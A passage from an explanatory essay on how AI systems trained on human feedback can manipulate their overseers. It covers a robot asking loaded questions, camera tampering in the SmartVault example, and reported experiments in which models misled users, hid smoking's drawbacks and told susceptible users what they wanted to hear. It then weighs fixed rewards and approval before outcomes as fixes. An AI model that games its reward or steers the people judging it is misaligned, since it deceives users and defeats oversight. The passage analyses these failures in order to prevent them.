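Suppose the robot defines what she wants as whatever she says. An honest question gets a yes three times in four and is worth 3 on average. A loaded question always gets a yes and is worth 4, so the robot asks the loaded one. If instead her wishes were settled before the robot spoke, and her answer is only evidence of them, the robot learns nothing from the loaded question. That question is then worth only 1, so the robot asks the honest one.

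The rule that limited the prosecutor also gives a simple check on whether a system can rig what it learns. The system's possible later estimates should average out to its present one. A robot that could ask a loaded question and be sure of raising its estimate from 75% to 100% would fail this check.

Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that this helps. They also trained models with a reward based on the correct answers, which no argument could change. Those models were right more often, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. The same kind of training worked better with this reward, so the weakness was in the original reward.

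But somebody had to know the correct answers first. For the reading questions, three to five people had worked them out with no time limit, and for the programs there was a long list of tests. Nobody has such a list for a new city's transit system, and waiting twenty years to see how it works would make training very slow. A reward fixed in advance also can't adjust when people change their minds for good reasons. Nor does it solve the problem of unreliable overseers, because the robot would still do better by steering them than by consulting them.

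### Approval before the outcome

The overseer could also judge a plan before anyone carries it out, and the system's reward could depend only on that judgement. In the SmartVault, people judge videos of how things will turn out, so a video that falsely shows the diamond as safe earns the same approval as one that truthfully shows it. If the owner instead judged the planned actions and ignored the video, tampering with the camera would earn the system nothing extra unless it got her to approve of the tampering itself.

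In one setting of Williams and colleagues' experiment, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks to get more users to try it. If the model had been rewarded only for ratings users gave before acting on its advice, what they did next would not have affected its reward.

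Early approval wouldn't help in the therapy setting. Users there rated a single reply immediately, before living with its consequences, and the model still learned to tell the susceptible ones what they wanted to hear. Early approval removes the incentive to arrange a flattering outcome, but not the incentive to make the proposal itself appealing. The overseer therefore needs to think about what will follow and be harder to win over than a user looking for encouragement.

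It also limits the system to plans she can evaluate. Suppose the best plan she can understand keeps the diamond safe 90% of the time, and a plan too complicated for her would keep it safe 99% of the time. If she approves only what she understands, she accepts ten times the risk of theft. If she starts approving complicated plans because earlier ones turned out well, she is judging by outcomes again, and the system has a reason to make the outcomes look good.
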